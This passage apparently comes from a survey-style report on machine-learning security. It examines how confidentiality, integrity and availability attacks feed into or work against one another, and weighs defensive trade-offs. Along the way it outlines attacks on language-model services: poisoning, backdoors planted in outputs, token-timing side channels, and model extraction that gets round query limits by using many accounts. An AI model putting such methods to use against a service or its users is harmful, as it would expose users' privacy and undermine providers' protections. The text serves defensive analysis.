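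One way to separate availability attacks from integrity attacks is to ask whether the user can tell that something is missing. If an attack makes a chatbot decline to discuss a restaurant's reviews, the user can see the refusal and look elsewhere. If the attack instead makes the chatbot summarise only the good reviews, the user gets a misleading answer and has no reason to check it.

### How one violation leads to another

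Attackers often compromise one security property in order to attack another. Vassilev and colleagues say that extracting a model is often a step towards other attacks, because knowing its architecture and parameters allows more powerful white-box methods. Poretschkin and colleagues accordingly treat encrypting a model as partly a way to protect its integrity. A stolen model could also help an availability attacker, because attacks that induce long outputs, such as Engorgio, depend on access to a model's internals.

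Corrupting a model can also expose the people in its training data. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of attacks on data and models, Wang and Luan (2026) report that poisoning can make membership inference easier, a confidentiality attack that tests whether a certain record was in the training set. A simple version guesses that the record was included if the model's error on it is unusually low. Poisoning can make the model fit its training examples more closely than other data, which widens the difference in error between them. Vassilev and colleagues cite similar findings for attacks that estimate what share of the training data has a sensitive attribute.

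A loss of availability in one part of a system can cause an integrity failure in the parts that depend on it. Papernot and colleagues note that a model may give wrong results if some of its inputs are missing, so an attacker can cause errors by cutting off a data source. When a safety filter is overloaded, its operator must either block everything or let requests through unchecked.

The length and timing of answers matter to both availability and confidentiality. Chatbots usually send their answers in small encrypted packets as the model generates them. Encryption hides the words but not the packets' size or timing. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that uses these patterns to infer the topic of a user's prompt. The attacker does not recover the conversation, but revealing that someone has asked about a certain illness or political movement could still harm them.

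Sending tokens in groups defends against the Fill and Squeeze attack but does not necessarily protect users' privacy. *Whisper Leak* reports that its attack for inferring prompt topics also works against providers that group tokens. An operator who tests a change to response timing against only one of these attacks could wrongly conclude that the problem is solved.

The same technique can serve different goals without one attack leading to the other. Rowhammer can ruin a model's accuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues report that it has also helped researchers extract convolutional neural networks. Evidence that someone has disturbed the memory is therefore a reason to check for theft, even if the model still works.

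One kind of attack can hinder another. Wang and Luan describe a defence in which the owner of a model subtly alters its answers so that anyone who trains a copy on them also copies a hidden backdoor. The answers remain useful to honest users, but the owner can make the stolen copy misbehave. The owner uses an integrity attack to protect confidentiality, much as publishers of unlearnable pictures use an availability attack to protect their data.

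### Defences that work against each other

A stricter filter blocks more hostile input but usually rejects more legitimate input too. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are hostile. At its normal setting, the filter catches 80 of the hostile requests and wrongly rejects 1% of the legitimate ones, or 99. At a stricter setting, it catches 95 but wrongly rejects 5%, or 495. The stricter setting therefore stops 15 more hostile requests and refuses 396 more legitimate ones.

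Blocking some legitimate requests to stop hostile ones may be worthwhile if a single hostile request could shut down a power station, but absurd if it would only deliver an advertisement. An attacker can also exploit the operator's reaction by sending a visible wave of hostile requests. The operator might then tighten the filter, and legitimate users would lose service without any further attack.

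Query limits cause a similar conflict. Limiting each user's queries makes a model harder to copy, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that such restrictions may also limit beneficial uses, and that attackers with enough resources can get around them. Wang and Luan cite a method, Lion, that trained a model to perform at about ChatGPT's level using 70,000 queries. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one account would need 70 days to send them, but 70 accounts could do it in a day. The same limit would be too low for a company that needs 5,000 answers a day for its customers.

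A provider can instead make each answer less informative, for example by withholding confidence values or adding small errors. This slows model theft and membership inference, but Wang and Luan note that altering outputs makes them less useful and takes extra computation. A doctor may need to know whether a diagnosis has 55% or 95% confidence, so removing the figure would take away part of the service.

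Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record, usually by adding random noise during training. It protects against membership inference and the reconstruction of training data, and researchers have also proposed it as a defense against targeted poisoning. However, Vassilev and colleagues point out that it can lower accuracy and does not prevent an attacker from extracting the model itself.

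Measures that keep a service fast can also leak information. If a server stores its work on one customer's prompt and reuses it when another customer sends the same text, the second customer gets an answer sooner. An unusually quick answer may reveal that someone else has sent that text. Storing this work separately for each customer closes the leak but saves less computation.

The operator of an industrial detector needs to retrain it as the plant changes, but the attack by Kravchik and colleagues depends on that retraining. Retraining less often gives the attacker fewer opportunities but leaves the detector more out of date. Having engineers check new readings against an independent instrument would ease this conflict, but only for measurements where the plant can afford a second instrument in a different location.

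### Whether the three-way division is still useful

The strongest reason to keep the division is that knowing an attacker's goal helps a defender predict what the attacker will try to leave intact, and so decide what to measure. For instance, an attacker who plants a backdoor has to preserve the accuracy that an indiscriminate poisoner tries to destroy. Wang and Luan sort attacks mainly by how they move between data and models, but keep privacy, integrity and availability as an "orthogonal lens" for describing the consequences.

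Researchers often classify the same attack differently, which critics of the three-way division can cite against it. A table in Wang and Luan's survey marks data poisoning only as an integrity attack, whereas NIST also lists it under availability. The table marks none of its ten attacks as an availability attack, although the text beside it mentions denial of service and inputs that exhaust resources. A company that planned its monitoring from the table alone would have no reason to look for the kind of poisoning that made SpamBayes unusable.

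Poretschkin and colleagues combine integrity and availability into one area of risk because the two overlap more in systems that learn from data than in ordinary software, but they still ask for a separate analysis of each. For integrity, the operator considers how someone might manipulate the data, the model or its outputs. For availability, the operator considers delays, interruptions, the number of people affected and the cost of downtime.

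The three categories therefore describe harm more reliably than they sort techniques, and they work best when the description names the victim. In the water plant, the detector gives a wrong result, which is an integrity failure for the engineers who trust it. If the overflow shuts down the plant, the town's residents lose their water, which is an availability failure for them. The engineers need a detector they can trust and the residents need another source of water, so a single label for the incident would leave out one of these needs.
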